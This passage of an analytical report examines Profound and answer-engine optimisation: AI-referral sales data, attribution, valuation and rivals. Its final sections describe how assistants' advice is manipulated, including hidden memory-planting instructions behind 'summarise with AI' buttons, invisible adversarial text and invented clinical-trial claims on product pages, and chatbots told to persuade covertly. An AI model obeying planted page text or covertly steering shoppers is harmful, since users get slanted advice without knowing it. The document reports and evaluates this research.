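| Search ad | 1,530.0 | 3,190.4 | $2.09 | 45% higher |
| Email | 215.9 | 513.5 | $2.38 | 32% higher |
| Affiliate link (the linking site earns a commission) | 42.5 | 152.6 | $3.59 | 86% higher |

A visitor from ChatGPT was worth more than one from social media ads and somewhat less than one from search. The small number of visitors was a bigger problem, as ChatGPT accounted for only about one visit in 1,450 and 0.05 percent of revenue.

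About 1.1 percent of visits from ChatGPT ended in a purchase. At that rate, Halden would sell two pairs of shoes from its 207 visits. If all 930 searches led to a visit to some shop, those shops would sell about ten pairs in total. The estimate combines two different samples and leaves out anyone who waits more than a day to buy, so it could easily be several times too low. Still, Halden would need a lot of recommendations to notice a difference in its sales.

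Other sources give conflicting figures on how readily AI visitors buy. Kaiser and Schulze cite a 2025 report by the software company Adobe, which found that visitors from AI assistants were 9 percent less likely to buy than other visitors. They also cite ThoughtMetric, which found purchase rates across 100 websites of 6.7 percent for AI visitors and 3.9 percent for visitors from unpaid search, and Seer Interactive, which found rates of 15.9 percent and 1.8 percent for the same two groups.

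Adobe's result is close to the academic one. The remaining difference could come from Adobe's sample of American retailers or from its comparison group, which combines high-value email visitors with low-value social media visitors.

The very favourable reports are harder to explain, but they may well reflect the mix of websites studied. Kaiser and Schulze found that in complicated categories such as finance, vehicles and business services, visitors from ChatGPT were more likely to buy than those from unpaid search. ChatGPT's share of traffic was also 4.6 times higher in these categories than in simple ones. AI visitors would therefore look better in a study with many business-services websites than in a study of clothes shops. Small samples may also contribute, since a shop with 50 AI visitors needs only a few chance sales to report a high conversion rate.

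Shoppers who come from ChatGPT also differ from other visitors. ChatGPT's share of traffic was 5.5 times greater on websites with younger visitors, and on those sites its visitors again bought more readily than visitors from unpaid search. Iannelli and Ai found that people who hadn't visited a shop in the past week were more than twice as likely as recent visitors to arrive through the assistant's link. Newcomers probably buy less readily than regular customers. If so, figures based on links understate the value of AI answers, because regular customers who ask an assistant for advice tend to reach the shop another way.

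For now, AI answers seem most useful to companies whose products people research before buying. Schulze says in Frankfurt School's *Where ChatGPT already works in online shopping* (2026) that ChatGPT's value for simple purchases is "currently limited". Cadwallader largely agrees about where AI matters most, so the sales pitch is stronger for a bank or a software company than for a sock maker.

The trend also favours Profound. The totals imply that the share of ChatGPT visits ending in a purchase rose from about 0.8 percent in the first half of the study to 1.1 percent in its last fourteen weeks. The average order fell from $152 to $136, which offset some of the gain.

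### Visits that shops credit to something else

Most shops use last-click attribution, which gives all the credit for a sale to the last link the buyer followed. Suppose a shopper reads about the Halden Arc in ChatGPT, types "halden arc" into Google and buys the shoes from the first result. The shop's software records a customer from Google and gives no credit to ChatGPT or to whoever got Halden into the answer.

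In Iannelli and Ai's panel, only 11 percent of visits to a shop in the day after an assistant recommended it came through the assistant's link, while 54 percent followed a web search. Some of these people would have visited anyway, but even among visits above each person's usual number, 81 percent showed no sign of the link. Searches made just before a person's first visit named the recommended product 28 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in earlier weeks.

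The same thing probably happens with Google's own AI summaries. Iannelli and Ai cite a Pew study that found people click search results less often when a summary appears. If Profound's Agent Analytics identifies visitors from AI assistants by the link they followed, it also misses people who read an AI answer and then reach the site another way.

About a fifth of the extra visits come through the AI link, so a shop could roughly correct for the rest by multiplying its sales from AI links by about five. This assumes that people who arrive by other routes buy at the same rate. The correction would also suit anyone who sells AEO, since an effect that leaves no record is easy to exaggerate.

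A randomised experiment would show whether AI answers bring customers. Iannelli and Ai suggest that an assistant could choose at random which of several suitable products to name. The assistant's owner would then compare purchases of a shoe, the Halden Arc, between shoppers who saw it named and shoppers who saw another shoe named. Nobody would get worse advice as long as the shoes were equally suitable.

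Such an experiment would need far more answers to measure sales than to measure visits. At the panel's rates, about 400 answers in each group would be enough to detect the rise in visits to the product's page. If naming the shoe raised purchases from 1 to 3 per 10,000 answers, detecting that rise with the usual 80 percent probability would take nearly 80,000 answers in each group. OpenAI could collect that many quickly, but no brand could do it alone.

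OpenAI may already have most of the data it needs to test whether its answers bring customers. People who ask the same question already get different brand recommendations by chance, and comparing what they went on to buy would be close to a real experiment. The comparison would have to allow for personalisation, because an assistant with a record of a user's marathon training is more likely to recommend shoes the user was going to buy anyway. OpenAI would also need sales records from the shops.

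A brand can run a weaker test by itself. In the randomised trial suggested for Ramp, the company could count new customers as well as mentions for each subject. That would show whether the pages bring in business, though some of the customers might have found them through Google.

### Profound's forecast for 2027

In June 2025, Profound predicted that AI conversations would drive "more than 50% of all online commerce" by 2027, or about $2.5 trillion a year. It said they already accounted for roughly 10 percent of referral traffic.

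The second claim is easier to check, and its figure looks far too high for online shops. In Kaiser and Schulze's data for February to August 2025, ChatGPT brought 4.1 million visits and links from other websites brought 353.5 million, so ChatGPT accounted for about 1 percent of the combined total. Profound may have measured other kinds of websites.

In the last fourteen weeks of the study, which include the month of the forecast, ChatGPT's links brought in 0.07 percent of the shops' revenue. Multiplying that by five to account for uncredited visits gives about 0.4 percent. To reach the forecast's 50 percent by the end of 2027, the share would have to double about every four months for two and a half years.

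ChatGPT's share of revenue in the study had been doubling about every two and a half months, which would be fast enough to make the forecast come true if it continued. New products often grow this fast when they start from almost nothing, but the audience has since grown much more slowly, with Gemini's up by about half in the year to October 2026. Most of the increase would have to come from existing users buying far more through AI, and none of the newer figures on users, searches or visits indicates a change that large.

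Reading two of its terms broadly could make the forecast correct. If "AI conversations" includes Google's AI Mode and "drive" includes any purchase where the buyer consulted an AI at some point, the share is much higher than 0.4 percent, though nobody can say how much higher. If "by 2027" means the start of the year, the forecast is almost certainly wrong, and it is very unlikely to come true by the end of the year either. Profound could still be a good business if AI answers influenced 5 percent of online commerce, but its customers shouldn't use the forecast to set their budgets.

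### Assistants that do the shopping

Cadwallader told Goldman in 2025 that he expected people to make purchases inside AI assistants, without clicking through to another site. A person who gets a recommendation may still look around before buying, and the panel's shoppers viewed two or more products slightly more often than usual after an AI answer. If an assistant chooses the product and pays for it, the shopper skips that step.

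This kind of shopping has started but is still uncommon. Agile Brand Guide reports that the electronics retailer Newegg had added checkout through Gemini, and cites a survey by the communications firm Channel V Media in which 7.7 percent of American adults used agentic AI. It also cites a later survey by Product.ai, which found that 21.6 percent of people who shop with AI let an assistant buy for them. Both figures come from companies with something to sell, and people who answer surveys about AI may use it more than others.

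Retailers disagree about whether to allow these agents on their sites. Amazon blocks agents from outside companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). An agent that recommends a product sold on Amazon may therefore have to leave the purchase to the shopper or buy somewhere else.

The ranking experiments give some idea of what might sway a shopping agent. If agents bought whatever they ranked first, the finely tuned text in Kong and colleagues' test would have won most sales on ChatGPT, but not on Claude. Wording seems to matter mainly when products are otherwise alike, so it would probably sway agents most on nearly identical goods, such as phone cables.

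Cheap, similar products are often routine purchases, where AI answers have had little effect so far. Kaiser and Schulze cite early research suggesting that shopping agents may be especially useful for such purchases. If that holds, the makers of these products, who now have the least reason to pay for AEO, could have the most.

Coming first would also become far more valuable, though it depends partly on luck. Two identical shoppers could send out the same agent and receive different shoes, so a brand would care how often it came first over thousands of purchases.

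On 3 December 2026, Profound announced Personal Agent Experience, a product for this market. It is meant to let brands identify personal AI agents on their websites, follow each agent's path and adapt the site to suit them. Agents are in one respect easier to study than people, because an agent that reads a shop's pages and then buys there leaves a record of the whole visit.

Many purchases will be harder to trace. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reports that retailers can see visits from AI agents but can't tie them to sales. An agent might compare prices at one shop and buy at another, or do the research and leave the purchase to its user. An agent that rules out Halden before opening its website wouldn't appear in its traffic data.

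Where agents buy on a shop's site, the shop could show half of the visiting agents one version of a product page and half another, with the same facts and price, and count the purchases. This experiment is very difficult with human readers. Profound could offer it to its customers, and the result would be much better evidence than a rise in a visibility score.

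## Is $1.8 billion a plausible price?

The price makes sense only if Profound keeps growing very fast for several years. Profound hasn't published its revenue, but indirect evidence suggests roughly $25 million to $40 million a year as of September 2026. If that is right, the investors valued the company at 45 to 70 times its annual revenue. It has much cheaper rivals and can operate only as long as the AI assistants' owners let it.

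### What a valuation leaves out

A startup's valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares. Investors paid $180 million for new shares in Profound. The $1.8 billion figure values all the older shares, including those held by founders and employees, at the same price, though nobody offered to buy the whole company for that amount.

*Peec AI doubles its valuation to $200M on GEO bet* (Dina, 2026) reports, citing the news site Sifted, that Peec AI, a Berlin-based rival of Profound, was in talks to raise around $10 million at a pre-money valuation of $200 million. A pre-money valuation leaves out the new cash. With that cash, Peec would be worth about $210 million, and the new investors would own about 4.8 percent of it.

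For Profound, Stanciuc, Everything-PR and Profound's own February release all give valuations without a label. Headline figures are usually post-money, but the rise since February depends on what each figure includes:

| February's $1 billion | September's $1.8 billion | Rise in the value of the existing business |
|---|---|---|
| Post-money | Post-money | 62% |
| Post-money | Pre-money | 80% |
| Pre-money | Pre-money | 64% |
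| Pre-money | Post-money | 48% |

The 80 percent in the headlines is therefore the highest of the four possibilities, and 62 percent is the most likely.

A valuation is also calculated as if all shares were identical, which they rarely are. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which come with a liquidation preference. If somebody buys the company, these investors can take back what they paid before the founders and employees get anything. They can instead convert to ordinary shares if their percentage of the sale price would be worth more.

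Profound's terms aren't public, but if the February and September investors both have the common version, they would do better than the other shareholders in a sale at $600 million, a third of the company's headline value. The September investors' 10 percent would be worth only $60 million as ordinary shares, so they would take back their full $180 million investment instead. The February investors, whose stake the new shares reduced from 9.6 to 8.6 percent, would take back $96 million instead of $52 million. The owners of the other 81 percent would get the remaining $324 million, compared with $488 million if all the shares were alike.

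A share with this protection is worth more than one without it, so pricing every share as if it had the protection overstates the company's value. This matters most to employees who hold ordinary shares or options.

### How much revenue Profound might have

Investors usually compare a software company's price with its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions. Latka's *Profound revenue, valuation & funding* (2026), from a database of software companies, notes that Profound has published no revenue figure. It gives an estimate of $6.8 million for 2025, which it credits to Fortune.

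This is a weak source. After an update in October 2026, the page still listed the February round as Profound's only one. Its figures for rivals also look low or out of date. It puts Peec at $10 million, which Peec had already reached in May, and AirOps at less than half of what the research firm Sacra estimates.

Still, the $6.8 million figure is a starting point for an estimate. Peec had $4 million in annual recurring revenue in November 2025, according to the headline of Everything-PR's *Berlin's Peec AI rockets to $4M ARR in ten months*. A year later it had $20 million, according to the company announcement in IT Business Net's *Peec AI doubles revenue in six months to hit $20M ARR* (2026). AirOps also grew fivefold in 2025, by Sacra's estimate. If Profound grew as much from September 2025, it had about $34 million when it raised the money.

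An estimate based on headcount is similar. Latka cites an estimate that Profound had 200 employees in May 2026, up from 62 the previous August. Peec has just over 100 employees, so it earns a little under $200,000 per employee. AirOps had nearly 100 at the end of 2025 and earned about $130,000 per employee. At those rates, a company with 200 employees would earn between $26 million and $40 million.

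Both methods assume that Profound resembles its rivals, and it may not. It sells to larger companies, which pay more, but it has also raised far more money and can hire people long before they bring in revenue. An ARR of $34 million would work out to about $34,000 a year from each of the 1,000 enterprise brands it claims as customers, or nearly seven times what Peec's average customer pays. That seems believable for companies like Walmart and Comcast.

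Profound's investors have presumably seen its actual revenue, which could be much higher. But Peec announced its ARR at $10 million and again at $20 million, and a company with $100 million would have had even more reason to do so. Profound hasn't announced its ARR, which is weak evidence that it is below $100 million, because many private companies never publish their revenue.

### What other companies were worth

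Investors valued Profound at $1.8 billion, only $100 million less than Adobe paid for Semrush, an established SEO software company with revenue of $444 million in 2025. Asplund's *Peec vs. Profound*, an article for Sacra, gives both Semrush figures and the prices of several other companies. The last column of the table shows the ARR Profound would need to justify $1.8 billion at each company's multiple, which is its price divided by its yearly revenue.

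| Company | Price | Yearly revenue | Multiple | ARR Profound would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peec, June 2026 | $210 million | $11.5 million | 18.3 | $99 million |
| AirOps, 2025 | $225 million | $13 million | 17.3 | $104 million |
| Peec, October 2026, at the same price | $210 million | $20 million | 10.5 | $171 million |
| Semrush, bought by Adobe | $1.9 billion | $444 million | 4.3 | $421 million |
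| Similarweb (web analytics) | $650 million | $250 million | 2.6 | $692 million |

The revenue figures for AirOps and for Peec in June are Sacra's estimates. Peec's price comes from talks that were still open in June, so it may have changed since.

If Profound had $34 million in revenue, its $1.8 billion price was about 53 times revenue, roughly three times Peec's multiple of 18 in June. That is less extreme than it sounds because, at fivefold growth a year, Profound would triple its revenue in about eight months. Peec's revenue grew so quickly that its multiple fell to 10.5 by October with no change in price.

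Growth explains most of the gap between the top and the bottom of the table. Suppose two companies each have $20 million in revenue. One doubles its revenue every year and the other grows by 18 percent, as Semrush did. After three years, the first has $160 million in revenue and the second has $33 million. At Semrush's multiple, the first would then sell for about $690 million and the second for about $140 million, so investors have reason to pay more for the first today.

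The comparison with Semrush has two other problems. ARR is what current subscriptions would bring in over a full year, while Semrush's $444 million is revenue from a completed year. For a company that grows fivefold, ARR is far higher than the past year's revenue. Adobe also bought control of Semrush and can sell Semrush's tools to its existing customers, whereas Profound's September investors bought about a tenth of the company.

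It is also too early to know how many of Profound's customers will stay. Roughly half of them probably joined within the past year or so, going by the company's own counts, and those on annual contracts may not have had to decide yet whether to renew. If many of them bought the software because their chief executives had asked about ChatGPT, renewals could be much lower than sales.

### The cost of asking every day

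Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, matters as much as growth. AI tracking costs more to provide than SEO tracking.

An SEO tool checks where a page ranks by copying Google's results automatically, which Asplund says costs close to nothing. An AI tracker has to get an assistant to write a new answer to every prompt, usually every day. If it sends the prompts through an API, it pays the model's owner for each answer. Peec uses browser automation instead, according to Sacra's *Peec*. A program opens the assistant's website, types in the prompt and waits for the reply. This avoids the API charge, but Peec has to pay for computers to run the browsers and engineers to repair the program whenever an assistant's website changes. Sacra thinks this probably leaves Peec with lower margins than ordinary software companies. Profound says it also captures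 answers from the browser, so it should have similar costs.

By its own figures, Peec has little revenue to cover the cost of each AI chat. It earns $20 million a year, or about $1.7 million a month, and its customers run more than 100 million chats a month, so it earns at most 1.7 cents per chat. If each chat cost Peec half a cent, chats would use up 30 percent of its revenue, and at a full cent they would use up 60 percent.

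More reliable scores would cost even more. Peec's basic unit is one prompt on one assistant for one day, so a customer with 150 prompts on three assistants gets 450 answers a day. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann recommended at least seven runs a day to track brands, which would take 3,150 answers a day. At 1.7 cents each, the customer's bill would rise from about $230 a month to about $1,600. A tracker therefore has to choose between noisy scores, high prices and thin margins, although cheaper models and computing would ease the problem.

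Profound's agents add another cost, because every draft and report requires running a model. They may still earn better margins than the dashboard, since a marketing department that pays a freelancer hundreds of dollars for an article won't worry much about a dollar's worth of computing.

### Cheaper rivals

Basic tracking is cheap. Otterly.AI starts at $29 a month. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, charges $50 a month for its AEO tool and includes it free in one of its larger packages. Peec charges $95 a month for 50 prompts, $245 for 150 and $495 for 350, with no limit on the number of users. To reach $100 million in ARR from 1,000 enterprise brands, Profound would have to charge them an average of $100,000 a year, about 17 times the annual cost of Peec's $495 plan. Revenue from smaller self-serve customers would lower the average needed, but probably not by much.

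Large companies do have reasons to pay more. Many won't buy software unless the supplier has passed security and privacy checks. Sacra names two, SOC 2 Type II (an outside audit of how a company protects data) and compliance with HIPAA (the US law on health records), and says Profound has an advantage over Peec here. This could win Profound a contract with a bank or an insurer even if Peec's charts were just as good. But a rival can gain the same advantage with some time and money.

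Profound's data are harder to copy, though rivals have large collections too. Semrush's AI tool draws on billions of prompts from its records of people's searches and online activity. Ahrefs, another SEO company, covers more than 400 million prompts derived from searches and connects them to its data on links and website traffic. Peec now reads its customers' server logs to see which AI crawlers visit, as Profound does. Profound's prompt panel may well be better than its rivals' data, but buyers have to rely on the company's own claim that it is.

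The startups differ more in what they do after the tracking. Peec still concentrates on measurement, though it has added recommendations and an agent. Evertune's founders are veterans of The Trade Desk, a platform for buying online ads. Everything-PR's *Evertune AI Brand Index* (2026) reports that the company has raised $19 million and measures brands across 11 AI models.

AirOps most resembles what Profound is becoming. It started by producing content, and Everything-PR's *AirOps* (2026) describes a platform that tracks a brand in AI answers and produces the articles and outside placements meant to change them. It also has a services team. That profile puts its funding at about $60 million, but Asplund's article puts it at $118 million. If a newer round explains the difference, the $225 million valuation is out of date and AirOps's multiple in the table is wrong.

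Ramp, the subject of Profound's best-known success story, is also an AirOps customer. Profound's founders promised "one system", but Ramp evidently uses two, so even this customer doesn't yet do all of this work in Profound. Ramp may use each system for a different job, and it may stop using one of them later.

The established suites are probably the greater danger. Semrush and Ahrefs can add AI tracking to a customer's existing SEO contract, so the customer doesn't need to find a new budget or approve a new supplier. Sacra says neither tool matches Peec's detail on individual prompts and cited sources, but a marketing team that checks its visibility once a month may not need that detail. Sacra points out that similar bundling squeezed independent sellers of rank tracking and web analytics.

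HubSpot is competing for the same buyers. Its articles *Profound vs. Semrush AEO* and *Ahrefs Brand Radar vs. Profound* compare its rivals with each other, and the second also offers HubSpot as an option. Since models tend to search for ready-made comparisons, an assistant asked whether to buy Profound could base its answer partly on a HubSpot page.

Building a competitor also doesn't take much money. Peec reached $20 million in ARR after raising $29 million, while Profound has raised more than eleven times as much. Profound may use its extra money to build something the others can't. But if $29 million is enough to build a good tracker, tracking alone won't support a price of $1.8 billion.

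### The assistants' owners

OpenAI and Google could tell a brand how often real users saw its name and which questions led to it, without sampled prompts or panels. In its profile of Profound, Sacra calls this a significant long-term risk and adds that platform owners could also sell brands a place in the answers. Sacra wrote this around the time of the August 2025 round, when the early signs were shopping features in ChatGPT and Perplexity's experiments with sponsored questions. By mid-2026, Asplund described OpenAI as adding checkout and moving towards ads.

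Ads would compete with Profound for marketing budgets. If Halden, the invented shoemaker, buys an ad in an assistant, the assistant's owner can report how many people saw it and how many clicked. AEO gives Halden a visibility score, but Halden has to guess how many sales resulted. A marketing chief will find spending on the ad much easier to defend.

The history of search suggests that companies will pay both for ads and for help appearing in unpaid results. In Kaiser and Schulze's sample of online shops, search ads and unpaid results brought roughly equal numbers of visits, so shops have reason to work on their unpaid results even when they can buy ads. Ads may even help Profound, which already sells a tool for managing them.

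Free reports from Google or OpenAI would hurt Profound more, because they would replace the tracking product it started with. Google could offer them by improving Search Console, but OpenAI might hold back because detailed reports would help brands learn how to influence ChatGPT, and companies that rarely appear in its answers would complain. Semrush built a business with $444 million in revenue while Search Console was free, partly because Search Console shows a company data about its own site but not its competitors' sites. A similar tool for ChatGPT would probably lower what Profound can charge for tracking, but some customers would still pay for it.

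The owners could also stop trackers from collecting answers by requiring a login on their assistants' websites, limiting questions per account, or blocking visitors that behave like programs. Sacra warns that a block by any major assistant would seriously damage Profound's service and force it into expensive workarounds. Profound would still have its panels and its customers' server logs, but it would lose the visibility scores that the rest of the product depends on.

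For now, the assistants' owners have little reason to keep trackers out. At five conversations a week per user, ChatGPT alone would handle about 26 billion a month. Peec's 100 million monthly chats, spread over several assistants, would be less than half a percent of that. Advertising could give the owners a stronger reason, because a program that reads an answer also loads the ads beside it, and advertisers don't want to pay for views by software.

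Blocking would hurt Semrush's AI tool and Peec too, so Profound wouldn't necessarily lose customers to them. But Adobe and HubSpot would still have their other products to sell, and Profound would have much less to fall back on.

### Why investors might pay it anyway

Sequoia Capital wrote in 2025 that "every company will need Profound to remain competitive". The backers also argue, more carefully, that brands want one neutral view across all the assistants. A brand might, for example, doubt OpenAI's account of how well its ads work.

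Profound's neutrality is a good reply to the threat from the assistants' owners, but it doesn't help much against Peec, Otterly, Semrush, Ahrefs or HubSpot, because none of them owns a major assistant either. A brand can get a neutral view from HubSpot for $50 a month. Profound has to be enough better than the other neutral companies to justify a much higher bill, and the experiments so far give little reason to think that any company has a secret method for changing AI answers.

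The backers also reply that the market will become much larger than the one for SEO software. Shopping agents would give brands a new kind of visitor to study, and Profound already has a product for that. Ads would bring in larger budgets. Asplund describes the same hope for the whole field, saying that if people buy directly in AI answers, companies like Peec could compete for the money that now goes to advertising platforms such as The Trade Desk, worth $9 billion, and AppLovin, worth $152 billion.

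The Trade Desk is the more useful comparison because it has done well by helping advertisers buy from many sellers without being owned by any of the largest ones. But its customers can measure what they bought. Profound would have to show that its work brings its clients customers, and last-click attribution hides most of the evidence. If randomised tests with shopping agents showed an effect on sales, the case for a high price would be much stronger.

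As a rough calculation, suppose Profound either reaches The Trade Desk's $9 billion within five years or is sold, with equal odds of a $1.9 billion price, like Semrush's, or a $300 million one. For the September investors to earn an average of 20 percent a year, the chance of reaching $9 billion would have to be about 43 percent. Ordinary liquidation preferences lower the required chance to about 38 percent, because the investors would get most of their money back in a $300 million sale. Later funding rounds would raise it again by shrinking their stake.

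A 38 percent chance seems far too high for a two-year-old company with this many competitors, but the calculation leaves out the very large successes that venture funds depend on. A 2 percent chance of becoming as big as AppLovin would by itself be worth about $3 billion on average, which is more than the $1.8 billion price. That price is reasonable for an investor who believes in that chance, but not for one who thinks it is closer to one in a thousand. Investors can't determine from Profound's revenue so far which estimate is right.

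## What does this do to the advice users get?

AEO can make AI advice better, as when a company corrects a false fact, or worse, as when a company invents a clinical trial. Experiments show that an assistant instructed to sell can steer most shoppers, and few of them notice. There is much less evidence about slant from the web pages an assistant reads, which is the part that brands can influence. Rules against the worst practices exist, but lawmakers wrote most of them with human readers in mind.

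### Would the user object?

A good rough test of what Halden did is whether a shopper who bought its shoes on an assistant's advice would feel cheated after finding out how Halden got into the answer.

| What Halden does | Would the shopper object? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a false statement about its shoes | No | The answer becomes more accurate |
| Publishes clear, true product data | No | The shopper would want the assistant to have it |
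| Asks a website to amend its page | Usually not | The site's editor can check the request and refuse it |
| Ranks itself first in its own "best shoes" list | Probably | Halden chose the winner before it started writing |
| Pays for praise without disclosure | Yes | The praise seems independent |
| Hides instructions to the assistant in a page | Yes | Halden is secretly giving orders to the shopper's adviser |

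Halden would lose nothing by telling every customer that it had corrected an error or published its shoe widths. Secret payments and hidden instructions work only if the shopper doesn't know about them. Self-ranking lists are in between. A reader who sees Halden's logo above the list can discount the ranking, but someone who reads only the assistant's answer may never learn who wrote the list.

These lists are common. An SEO consultant writing in Search Engine Journal searched data on Google's AI Overviews for "best software" pages on which a vendor ranked its own product, usually first, and found 184 pages from 146 brands.

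The test is better at identifying dishonesty than harm. A hidden instruction might promote a shoe that suits the shopper well, and a sincere correction might be wrong. It also matters whether a claim is true. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) distinguishes real evidence, such as a published trial, from vague phrases like "clinically proven" and from studies the company made up. The vague phrases are the hard case because shoppers are used to seeing them on a bottle and may ignore them there, but an assistant can repeat them without any sign that they came from the manufacturer.

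Most of the features Profound advertises would pass this test if what the customer publishes is true. Its tracking tools don't change answers, and its Content Optimization tool helps customers present their own pages. A comparison article drafted by its agents could be useful product information or a list that always ranks the customer first. Cadwallader advises against such lists, but the customer decides what to publish.

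The agents draft emails asking source websites to amend their pages. TBPN Digest reports that each agent needs customising to the brand's tone and priorities, so the brand also decides which pages to complain about. An email that points out a mistake and links to proof gives the editor something to check. An email that offered money or free products for an undisclosed change would be objectionable. Volume could also be a problem, because a hobby blogger who gets forty polite requests a week may agree to them without checking any. These are risks of the method, not accusations against Profound.

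The remedy in Cadwallader's neobank example included comments on Reddit. It's fine for the bank to comment under its own name, but posing as an ordinary customer would be undisclosed promotion. TBPN Digest's summary doesn't specify which it did.

Profound's own fact page, which lists what AI models "should" write, is harder to judge. Anyone can read the page, so the instructions aren't hidden. A user would probably accept the founding date in an AI answer but be less happy to learn that "a leading platform" was the company's own wording.

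### Planted instructions and invented claims

In the clearest documented case of hidden instructions, Microsoft's security researchers found companies trying to add themselves to the memories that many assistants keep about their users (Microsoft, 2026). Web pages offered a button to summarise the page with an AI assistant, and the button also sent the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

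The researchers reviewed links from email traffic for 60 days and found 50 such instructions from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several of the instructions concerned health or financial services, where bad advice can be especially harmful. A user who clicked a button could get slanted advice months later without knowing why.

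Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many changed an answer. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft also sells both an assistant and security software, so it has reasons to publicise the threat and its own protections. Still, 31 ordinary companies evidently thought the trick was worth trying. Most assistants let users view and delete stored memories, so users can check for it themselves.

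False claims can get into AI answers without any access to a user's memory. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC reporter Germain describes spending 20 minutes on a made-up article for his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, with himself as the champion. ChatGPT and Google's AI then repeated the claim to people who asked.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that he had no competition because hardly anyone searches for that subject. An invented claim about running shoes would have to compete with thousands of existing pages. The test is therefore poor evidence about popular products, but it is worrying for questions that few pages answer, such as whether a small local clinic is any good.

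### When every seller does it

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) studied what happens when several sellers try to manipulate the same assistant. They made web pages for invented cameras and added text meant to sway the model, some of it invisible to human readers. With the added text, Microsoft's Bing Copilot recommended an invented camera 59 percent of the time, up from 34 percent and slightly more often than it recommended cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm.

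They then had four invented products compete and varied how many of the sellers cheated. A seller always got more recommendations by cheating, however many rivals were already doing it. But when all four cheated, each got fewer recommendations than if none had, a pattern game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Shoppers lost out too, because Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when several pages were manipulated.

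The tests used 2024 systems, and Microsoft began adding protections after the researchers warned it. The researchers also told the assistants to search their test site, so the pages didn't have to rank in an ordinary web search. Martinez accepts that the sellers interfered with each other once the model had their pages, but says this doesn't show what would happen on the ordinary web.

Even an assistant that has learned to ignore hidden commands has to consider some product descriptions. Chu and Hou tested whether ordinary-looking marketing text creates the same incentives. They gave three models ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and ingredients. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. With neutral descriptions, the models recommended the real brand every time. The researchers then added made-up evidence, such as a clinical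 trial that never happened, to some of the invented brands' descriptions.

| Invented brands with made-up evidence | Real brand recommended | Average share for each brand with made-up evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | n/a |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

The first brand to lie gains enormously, but the gain almost disappears once the others lie too. Honest small brands do worst. In 1,414 trials where only some of the invented brands made claims, the models never chose a brand that made none.

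The nine invented brands got no recommendations when all of them were honest and about 6 percent between them when all of them lied. Lying therefore leaves them slightly better off as a group, unless the work or the legal risk outweighs that gain, so this isn't quite the prisoner's dilemma Chu and Hou liken it to.

When one brand lies, the models recommend it to four in five shoppers, though only the lie sets its product apart. Nearly everyone is recommended the famous brand when all nine lie, just as when none do. But if one of the nine had run a real trial, the models probably couldn't have distinguished its claim from the false ones.

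The products in this test were identical, which exaggerates the effect of words. When the products differed, their ratings, prices and reviews explained 82 percent of the variation in rank. By the researchers' estimate, made-up evidence was worth as much as an extra 0.17 stars in a product's rating. That small advantage could be enough to put a cream rated 4.4 above one rated 4.5.

Claude Sonnet chose the lying brand 55 percent of the time when the claims were moderate but only 9 percent of the time when they were extreme, while GPT-4o mini chose it 92 percent of the time when the claims were extreme. Other researchers are trying to build detectors. *SCI-Defense* (2026) gives the example of a car-engine hose that moved from tenth place to first after its listing gained a passage that imitated a shopper's reasoning and criticized rival hoses. A filter that looks for commands would miss such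 a passage because it contains none.

### Does slanted advice change what people choose?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot. They secretly made one book in five "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

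| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

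Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The average score stayed low even with labels, and the labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the chatbot raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that these were the chatbots' most effective methods.

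The experiment also tested whether people object when they learn that a book was sponsored. Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and about two thirds took the dollar. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant 1 point in the search group. Most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it, though people might object more when the purchase matters more, as with a mattress or a pension.

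Halden can't instruct ChatGPT, so the 61 percent doesn't apply directly to AEO. Moving a brand's name higher in an answer is more like using the neutral chatbot, which had a small effect. But if Halden's pages led the assistant to praise the Halden Arc and describe its rivals flatly, the shopper would see something close to the persuasive version. No experiment has yet followed the whole path from a slanted web page through an assistant's answer to a purchase.

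The way assistants phrase their answers may add to the effect. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and AI Overviews on 117 real shopping questions, asking each question three times. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79 percent of the answers where it recommended something, compared with 7 percent for Gemini and 2 percent for AI Overviews. Yet two ChatGPT answers to the same question had only about 18 percent of their products in common. That figure is somewhat too low because the count treats different versions of a product's name as different products, but ChatGPT's picks were still clearly much less consistent than its wording suggested.

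A careful shopper can't fully check where a recommendation came from, either. In the same study, searches through ChatGPT's API returned 37 pages per question on average, while the answers cited about three. The shopper can't tell whether the other pages influenced the answer.

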